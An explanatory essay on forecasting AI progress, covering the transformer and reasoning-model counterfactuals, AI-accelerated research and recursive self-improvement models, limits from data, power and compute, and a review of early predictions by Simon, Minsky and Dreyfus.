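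Estimates differ widely on how far progress would have fallen behind without the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found it equivalent to a sevenfold increase in compute, which is about 20 per cent of nine years' gains on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The paper noted that this might be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues, who quote a figure of 60 from the same paper, estimated a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels. Compute for notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year, so by the 2023 estimate LSTMs would have needed a little over four more years of growth to match that year's transformers.

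Even that assumes investors would have kept paying for it. Worse models would have attracted less money, and that could have made the delay much longer. But somebody else might have found a design about as good. The Facebook system shows that other people were looking in the same area, though nobody knows whether it would have scaled as well. The long-run trend might have continued through 2017 with a delay of a few years, but a forecaster in 2016 had no solid reason to expect that.

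### Reasoning models

The second case is models trained to reason at length before answering, starting with o1, which OpenAI released as a preview in September 2024.

Several people described this idea in outline well before it worked, though none of them could have said how large the gain would be. Google researchers showed in 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs that search before they act, joined OpenAI to make such methods general. He wrote publicly that the benefits could be huge even if each answer became a thousand times slower and more expensive. Aschenbrenner's forecast of June 2024 also relied on models learning to use much more computation per problem.

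Extending the trend line also worked fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that extending the capability trend from the start of September 2024, which they chose as the hardest date for the method, would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. The forecast was roughly right even though every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model rather than the older kind.

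Without reasoning models, progress would probably have continued at a slower pace. GPT-4o scored 1.77 on Ho's scale in May 2024. Nine and a half months later, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, scored 2.09, a rise of about 0.40 a year. The frontier had been rising by 0.35 a year before the spring of 2024 and rose by 0.69 a year afterwards. So models without reasoning training roughly kept to the old trend, and reasoning supplied most of the acceleration. Two models from one company are thin evidence, but Gundlach and colleagues also cite a calculation that the switch to reasoning was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute.

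The timing doesn't fit perfectly. Ho's analysis puts the change of pace in April 2024, five months before o1, and Epoch AI says only that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The statistical method also reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, when tested on simulated data that had none.

### Is something still missing?

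In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the next five years an age of scaling. He said the field was returning to an "age of research", but with much bigger computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything by itself. In his view, models learn general lessons from their training far less well than people do, and nobody yet knows how to fix this. He guessed that a system able to learn as people do was five to 20 years away.

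A year later, the evidence on his diagnosis is mixed. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, which would be surprising if pretraining had stalled. But if new methods produced the drop, it fits his account of a return to research. Kaplan's remark that recent gains have come mostly from algorithms also fits that account.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks that scaling up language models won't be enough. He wants systems that learn a model of the physical world, largely from video, and use it to plan. In talks in 2023 he argued that language models have a mathematical flaw. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a 500-token answer has a less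 than 1 per cent chance of staying correct.

This argument is weaker now because it relies on the assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake, and reasoning models often do. But LeCun's broader claim about the physical world doesn't depend on this argument, and success at mathematics and programming doesn't refute that claim.

A more general form of the objection is that current systems might lack one discovery or five, without specifying what they are. Nobody can know the number until they have made the discoveries, and fitting a curve to today's models can't determine it. If the discoveries have to come one after another and each takes nine years on average, the expected wait is nine years for one and 45 years for five.

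In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replied to this objection by estimating how long a new paradigm would take to arrive if human-level AI does need one. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the law suggests a wait of another nine years for an equally important advance, with a 25 per cent chance of no more than three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the middle estimate is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance of no more than about five.

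The rule follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one paradigm and the next. If the last one came T years ago, the chance that the next comes within t years is t/(T + t). With T = 9, that gives:

| Wait for the next paradigm | Chance that it arrives in time |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% |
| 9 years | 50% |
| 27 years | 75% |
| 81 years | 90% |

Alexander is right that "we need a new paradigm" doesn't mean "not for decades". But the same formula gives a one in four chance of waiting more than 27 years, which he doesn't dwell on, and it covers the wait for only one new paradigm. Its only information about AI is a date, so it mainly shows how little can be predicted from dates alone. In 2000, counting from 1967, Alexander's date for networks with several layers, it would have given deep learning a 23 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, which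 it did.

The landmarks on his own list aren't evenly spaced either. The gaps after 1967 are 43, seven, five and two years. Ideas might be coming faster, or recent ones might seem more important because we remember them better. In 2050, people may not think that human feedback for chatbots, his entry for 2022, belongs on the same list as the transformer.

Alexander also gives reasons why the rule might predict too slow a pace. The number of researchers has grown very fast, and AI can increasingly help them. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale it up, whereas today's companies could give a promising new design enormous amounts of compute at once. He also thinks companies have little reason to look for a replacement while language models still improve. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the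 proposals they already had, and then progress would continue from the same level.

That last step is the least certain because it assumes that one of the existing proposals would work and that people could tell. It may be hard to tell because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, an idea whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. A company might have to risk a very expensive training run to find out.

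The case that new ideas arrive steadily is much stronger for small improvements than for rare, large ones. If a hundred independent improvements of similar size arrive in a typical year, the number will usually vary by only about 10 per cent from one year to the next. If most of the gain comes from one idea a decade, most years will have no such idea, and ten years of data may contain only one example.

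### When AI does some of the research

Any steady rate of new ideas depends on how much research people do, and AI has begun to change that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Infobae reports that the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the capability index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

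The result depends on what METR counted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual engineers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

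Well-informed forecasters had expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the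 lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

Both could be true if the change came late in the autumn, or if he was talking mainly about faster releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that more frequent model releases can look like faster progress when the data is prepared in certain ways. The October report is better evidence than an interview remark because it came with measurements. It also shows that having AI write most of the code isn't enough to double the pace, since people still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish.

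Cunningham and colleagues worked out when such a speed-up would keep going by itself. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Against this, ideas get harder to find. A simple version, with the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, is

dA/dt = gA^E

where A is algorithmic efficiency, g sets the initial pace and E is the combined strength of the feedback. If E is below 1, growth gradually slows. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. With A and g both starting at 1, small differences in E eventually matter enormously:

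| Algorithmic efficiency | E = 0.9 | E = 1 | E = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| After 5 years | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| After 10 years | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite, and a shortage of compute, data or human judgement would lower E along the way. But the three cases are almost the same after a year, which is about as long as the measured acceleration has lasted. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1 to 50 times a year, which is too wide a range to distinguish 2.6 from 2.9.

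Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9 per cent. Over ten points, that multiplies productivity by 2.4, whereas 15 per cent would multiply it by four. They add that the effect has been rising lately, and they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

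Scale-dependent ideas complicate this estimate. If some of the measured algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than past trends suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the bias is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, before their compute grows much. In a hypothetical example with a full year between models, a company triples its compute and measures a 3.3-fold gain from its new methods. Testing the same methods at the previous year's compute would have shown a 2.5-fold gain. Using the lower figure reduces the yearly growth rate by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. That difference matters in a calculation this close to a threshold, though more frequent measurements would shrink it.

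Davidson asks companies to publish this comparison, which they could presumably make from their own records. Anthropic has been reluctant to disclose that much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended the removal of evidence from METR's report, saying it was commercially sensitive and that explaining the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

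## Do shortages of data and computing power upset the forecasts?

Forecasts of a shortage of training text have so far been less accurate than forecasts of AI progress. In 2022 researchers predicted that developers would use up the best text by about 2024, but developers then learned to filter and reuse text better. A slowdown in the growth of computing power looks harder to avoid, and it could delay some milestones by four to seven years, according to one published model.

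### How much text a model needs

By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which Chinchilla followed, a developer with D tokens should build a model with D/20 parameters. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, training it takes 6 × (D/20) × D FLOP. Solving for D, with C as the training compute, gives

D = √(20C/6)

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Above most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 18 trillion |
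| Grok 4, the largest known run according to Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion |
| A hundred times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁸ | About 400 trillion |
| Possible by 2030, in a 2024 estimate | 2 × 10²⁹ | About 800 trillion |

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed, though much of it is of poor quality. The largest training sets known at the time held about 15 trillion tokens.

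Because the text needed grows with the square root of compute, a developer that quadruples its compute every year needs only to double its text each year. But the supply of web text grows by only 3 per cent a year, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. If demand doubles every year, finding twice as much text postpones the shortage by only one year, and finding ten times as much postpones it by a little over three. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the amount of text in the world and still get the date of the shortage roughly right.

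### The text that was supposed to run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of a data shortage. It estimated the supply of high-quality text in books, scientific papers, code and the better parts of the web, and compared it with the growth of training sets, which had been doubling about every 16 months. It concluded that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026, and that lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

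The forecast predicted the growth in demand fairly well. It put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, and in 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Demand had passed the estimated supply at least as soon as predicted, but the text hadn't run out. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the team's revised 2024 paper, gives two reasons. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than curated collections, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. They also found that a model could usefully read the same text several times, which multiplied it by another two to five.

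The revised stock was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The middle estimate of when it would run out moved from 2024 to 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. A 30-fold increase in the stock is nearly five doublings, so we would expect a delay of about four years.

It is too early to judge the revised forecast. Under the 20-token rule, Grok 4 would have needed only about a seventh of the revised stock, even if all its compute had gone into pretraining. But many developers train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained with Grok 4's compute would need about 130 trillion tokens. Epoch AI calculated that developers would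 exhaust the stock by 2025 if they used a hundred times the recommended ratio. Developers keep the sizes of their training sets secret, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to running out. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, which would be odd if the company were already short of text.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues listed reasons their forecast might fail. One was the development of automatic ways to pick out good text from bad sources, and within a year researchers had shown how well this could work. Villalobos and colleagues had foreseen the kind of discovery that would prove them wrong, but they had no way to work out when it would come or that its effect would be as large as a factor of five. Their 2022 dates assumed no major innovation in the use of data, which they knew was unrealistic. The 2024 version does better by treating the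 shortage as a problem that developers will probably solve. Epoch AI expected developers to succeed because they would spend far more on the problem once text became scarce, but it admitted that it could not predict which methods would work.

### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in 2023. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text. Meaningful gains continued until about 16 passes and ended at about 40. Their formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful is

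D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/15.4))]

where U is the amount of distinct text and n is the number of passes.

| Passes over the text | Worth this many times the text in fresh data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

The compute a text can support grows with the square of its length, so four passes would be enough to support about 14 times as much compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the last row implies a ceiling on the effective amount of text, however many passes are made.

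Even this ceiling may be too high. Kim and colleagues trained models of various sizes on 200 million tokens of web text and found that too many passes made the loss rise again, because the models were memorising the text. Making the model larger didn't help much either, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff's formula can't produce a rise in loss from repeated passes. His team knew about the problem and left out most of the runs that showed it when they fitted the formula. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the ceiling depends on the size of the model and on how much text it has per parameter, so no single number of useful passes applies to every developer.

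Kim and colleagues then got better results by using weight decay at 30 times the usual strength. This standard technique pulls parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation. With the stronger weight decay, results kept improving as models got larger. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one very large model. They estimated that the combined method needed about a fifth as much text as the standard one to reach the same loss. If that held for the largest models, it would postpone a shortage by more than two years.

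The estimated saving in text is for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, and it was extrapolated from small models. Llama 3's training set was 75,000 times as large as the experiment's. The experiment's curves predict that the saving will persist with more text. The experiment is better evidence that developers had not tried very hard to save text, since they had little reason to while it was plentiful.

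A developer that runs out of text can also keep making its models larger. Epoch AI used the Chinchilla formula to estimate that, with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equal to about a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off.

### Text that models write

Paying people to write more is too expensive to be practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Models write much more cheaply, and OpenAI's were already producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

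A model's writing may contain little that the model had not already learned. If developers repeatedly train models on other models' output, the text the new models produce can become more uniform and less realistic. Researchers call this model collapse. Mixing in human writing reduces the risk.

Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures of ordinary and synthetic text by training more than 1,000 language models. Web pages rephrased by a model were no better than the originals when used alone. But when the training set was large, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on textbooks written entirely by models gave noticeably worse results on many subjects. A larger model didn't necessarily write better training text than one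 with about 8 billion parameters. Adding rephrased text can therefore make a limited supply of human text much more useful for training, but it doesn't remove the need for human text.

A model can learn from a weaker model's writing only if the weaker model writes better than it normally does. Epoch AI considered a new model trained with ten times the compute of the older model that writes its text. Letting the older model reason step by step takes ten times the compute per token but improves the quality about as much as ten times the training compute would. If the older model has N parameters, the new one has about 3.2N. Generating a token normally takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so with step-by-step reasoning each token takes 20N FLOP, and training on it takes 6 × 3.2N, or about 19N. Synthetic text would thus roughly double the compute needed. At the recent growth rate of training compute,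 a doubling takes about half a year, which is a short delay for an unlimited supply of text. But as of 2024, nobody had shown that this worked for pretraining a leading model.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of quality when a program can check the answers. A model can attempt a mathematics problem a thousand times, and the developer can keep only the correct solutions. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about a hundred times as much compute to generate games as to train the network. For tasks like these, compute can replace human data almost completely, as long as there are enough problems and a reliable way to check the answers. Those are much less certain for work such as writing a good biography, which no program can mark as right or wrong.

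*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an AI discussion forum, suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out what a model has already learned from text, rather than create general new abilities. If so, reinforcement learning would eventually be limited by the same shortage of data. This doubt is harder to maintain for mathematics now that models have solved problems that no person had solved. So far, though, success on checkable problems is only weak evidence about work that is difficult to check. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world.

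### How large could a training run be by 2030?

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether anything physical would stop training compute from growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four limits:

| Limit | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
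| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the chips. A model has to finish learning from one batch of text before starting the next, so even unlimited chips could not make training instantaneous. The data range is wide mainly because it includes pictures and video, whose value for training a language model is uncertain. Epoch AI guessed that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, that adds about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text.

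Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electrical power would be the first constraint. The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as much compute. Better chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by a factor of two and a longer run by a factor of three, for a combined factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts, compared with the average of 477 gigawatts that the whole United States generates.

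By November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept growing at that pace, it would reach 6 gigawatts in about 2030. Two years on, the power forecast looks sound, although each of these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4 and companies don't have to devote a whole site to one model.

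Colossus 2 in Memphis has slightly less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity, because its chips are newer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site is equivalent to 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months at 40 per cent of their peak speed for eight-bit arithmetic. This is a tenth of the 2030 figure but 40 times Grok 4's training compute. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to be the only reason nobody has announced a much larger training run. Companies also need chips for experiments and serving customers.

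A power shortage is easier to forecast than a text shortage because the ways around it are mostly familiar. Powering Colossus 2 required no new discoveries. Its owner installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. A forecaster who knows how long turbines and power lines take to build can estimate how much power a determined company will be able to get. There is no similar schedule for learning how to train a model on less text.

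### The growth of compute is slowing

Growth in the supply of new chips has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips.

The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the total at the end of that year. If they started with 20 per cent and both rates continued, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per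 cent after five. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the world's total.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, runs would reach that size in late 2029, but at 2.5-fold a year they would not reach it until early 2032.

Companies could avoid the slowdown only by spending much more. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1 per cent of world output. Once the leading companies could no longer take a larger share of that investment, fourfold growth would require the total to more than double every year. Even if it only doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Accounting for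 this limit improves the forecast, since simple extrapolation would miss the slowdown.

### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned such a slowdown into dates. Their argument, which concerns METR's time horizon, has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on AC, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms.
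2. Algorithms improve through experiments, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β)E^λ. Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ is the benefit from using more, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
3. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute, A and C both grow in step with the total. The steady growth of the horizon since 2019 then implies that its growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

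So if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon doubles half as often. Suppose a milestone is six doublings away and each takes seven months, so it should arrive in three and a half years. If compute growth halves after two years, the milestone will arrive a year and a half late. A milestone eight doublings away would be more than two and a half years late, because more of its doublings would come after the slowdown.

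Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. On that projection, AI reaches a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. An 80 per cent success rate, which would be much more useful to an employer, comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

They tested the first step on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which only the compute varied and the algorithms stayed the same. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the top, but less so after they adjusted for how well each model had used its compute. They reasonably call this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

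The second step is more doubtful because it assumes that only compute limits research. It explicitly rules out AI speeding up the discovery of better algorithms by doing researchers' work. If METR is right that AI's help with research was the main reason Anthropic's progress sped up, the pace of progress can change a great deal without the change in compute that the model requires. The predicted delays may then be too long. But AIs that do research still need chips for their experiments, so they might only postpone the effect of a slowdown.

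Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 11-fold. If spending stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the old rate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 60 per cent as fast on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms slowed in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, growth would fall to about 30 per cent of its original pace. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that gains like those of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. Progress slows in all these scenarios but does not stop, so a forecast that said only that "scaling will hit a wall" would be wrong in each.

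### Investors and governments

Epoch AI's 2024 study examined what was technically possible, but not whether anyone would pay for it. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, projects that the main trends will continue until 2030, but lists a change in investors' mood and tight regulation among the most likely reasons they might not. As of June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. From then on, they would have to borrow, use their savings or raise money from investors to keep building at that rate. Scaling laws can't predict how long lenders will keep lending. Demand has been very strong, however. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

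Governments can also change the supply of computing power. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the newsletter ChinaTalk reports that leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. It cites an estimate that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. This fits the growth rate Ord cites for effective compute, which is twelvefold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold increase takes a little over 13 months.

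The measured gap is only about seven months. ChinaTalk attributes most of the difference to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of a better one, and cites an estimate that this recovers 6.5 months. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defences, but if they hold, the gap should widen towards 13 months even if neither side's compute changes.

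## How did AI forecasts made before 2020 turn out?

Several founders of AI research gave dates that were far too early, and their best-known critic described limits that computers later passed. Forecasters who extrapolated the growth of computing power did better on timing but were often wrong about how AI would work.

### Ten years to a chess champion

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had already helped write one of the first AI programs when they made four predictions in 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces much of the talk. They gave each prediction ten years:

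| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, a 63-year-old problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| A computer would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date, though an audience in 1997 took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
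| Most theories in psychology would take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | This has not happened, though many psychologists adopted the language of information processing |

"Heuristic Problem Solving" (Simon and Newell, 1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Both took about 40 years. A computer proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. If the Robbins conjecture wasn't important enough to count, the theorem prediction took even longer to come true.

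Simon and Newell admitted that they had few examples. One program had learned to tell two letters apart, another designed small electric motors, and a computer in Illinois composed music. Their own program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. They believed that these programs already contained the elements of a general theory. According to this theory, people solve hard problems by searching through possibilities using rules of thumb, called heuristics, and a computer could do the same.

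A year later they and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would achieve the rest. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) checked their progress. Their chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960 and had not improved since. The logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics, so even the Logic Theorist's success was poor evidence that heuristics were essential.

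Long after the deadline, Simon (1973) still saw no reason to think that AI needed "new and hitherto unknown" kinds of problem-solving to deal with problems that have no clear goal or procedure. The first premise of the modern argument is also that known methods are sufficient, and in Simon's case it was wrong. But Simon and Newell had no measured trend to support their forecast. They were guessing from a handful of programs, each of which did one thing, that the same approach would work for everything else.

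### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's eight

Simon also famously wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts in their original context, traces this prediction to a 1960 essay about what management would look like in 1985, though people often date it to 1965.

Simon's claim about what machines could do was as bold as it sounds, and it failed. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the essay goes on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at nursing, the person has the comparative advantage in nursing.

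Herbert Simon's forecast about jobs is rarely quoted, but it was much better than his more famous predictions. He expected people to keep work that involved rough terrain, flexible use of the hands and senses, or dealing with customers face to face. Langlois (2002) judged in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the predictions in Simon's essay had held up remarkably well.

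In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. Minsky may never have made this forecast, which is the one people most often hold against him. He denied it at the time and later said the journalist, Brad Darrach, had made it up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey, a Stanford robot, could travel about the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. A researcher on the Shakey project said the team had never demonstrated the robot to Darrach.

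Even without the quotation, Minsky was too optimistic. In 1967 he wrote in his own book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which means by 1992 to 1997 if a generation is 25 to 30 years.

Other early forecasters moved their dates. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would cause an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, said in 1977 that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and might take anywhere from five to 500 years.

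### What Dreyfus said computers could not do

Many AI researchers thought Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, should not be writing about their field. His 1965 report described a pattern of early success on easy cases followed by stagnation. Machine translation was the clearest example. Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries, but five American government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations.

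Dreyfus thought the common cause was that people don't solve problems only by search. He analysed a chess player who noticed an opponent's undefended rook by "zeroing in" on a promising part of the board, without checking every piece. The player then worked out how to attack it by "counting out" possibilities, as a program does. A program that can't zero in has to examine every possible sequence of moves. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking four moves ahead for each side means about 650 billion sequences, whereas a person considers fewer than 100 positions.

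He sorted tasks by whether a digital computer could ever do them:

| Task | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | When computers did it well |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a typed page | Possible | 1970s |
| Chess | Possible only to a small extent | 1997, against the world champion |
| Go | Possible only to a small extent | 2016, against one of the world's best players |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Impossible | 1990s for handwriting on cheques, 2010s for photographs |
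| Translating ordinary language | Impossible | Late 2010s |
| Solving riddles | Impossible | Early 2020s |

Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of the AI of the 1960s held up better than his claims about what computers could never do. Muehlhauser finds the criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Researchers never got good translation or image recognition by writing down rules. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that won at Go in 2016, used a neural network to pick out promising moves and a search to examine them, which is quite close to what Dreyfus called "zeroing in" and "counting out".

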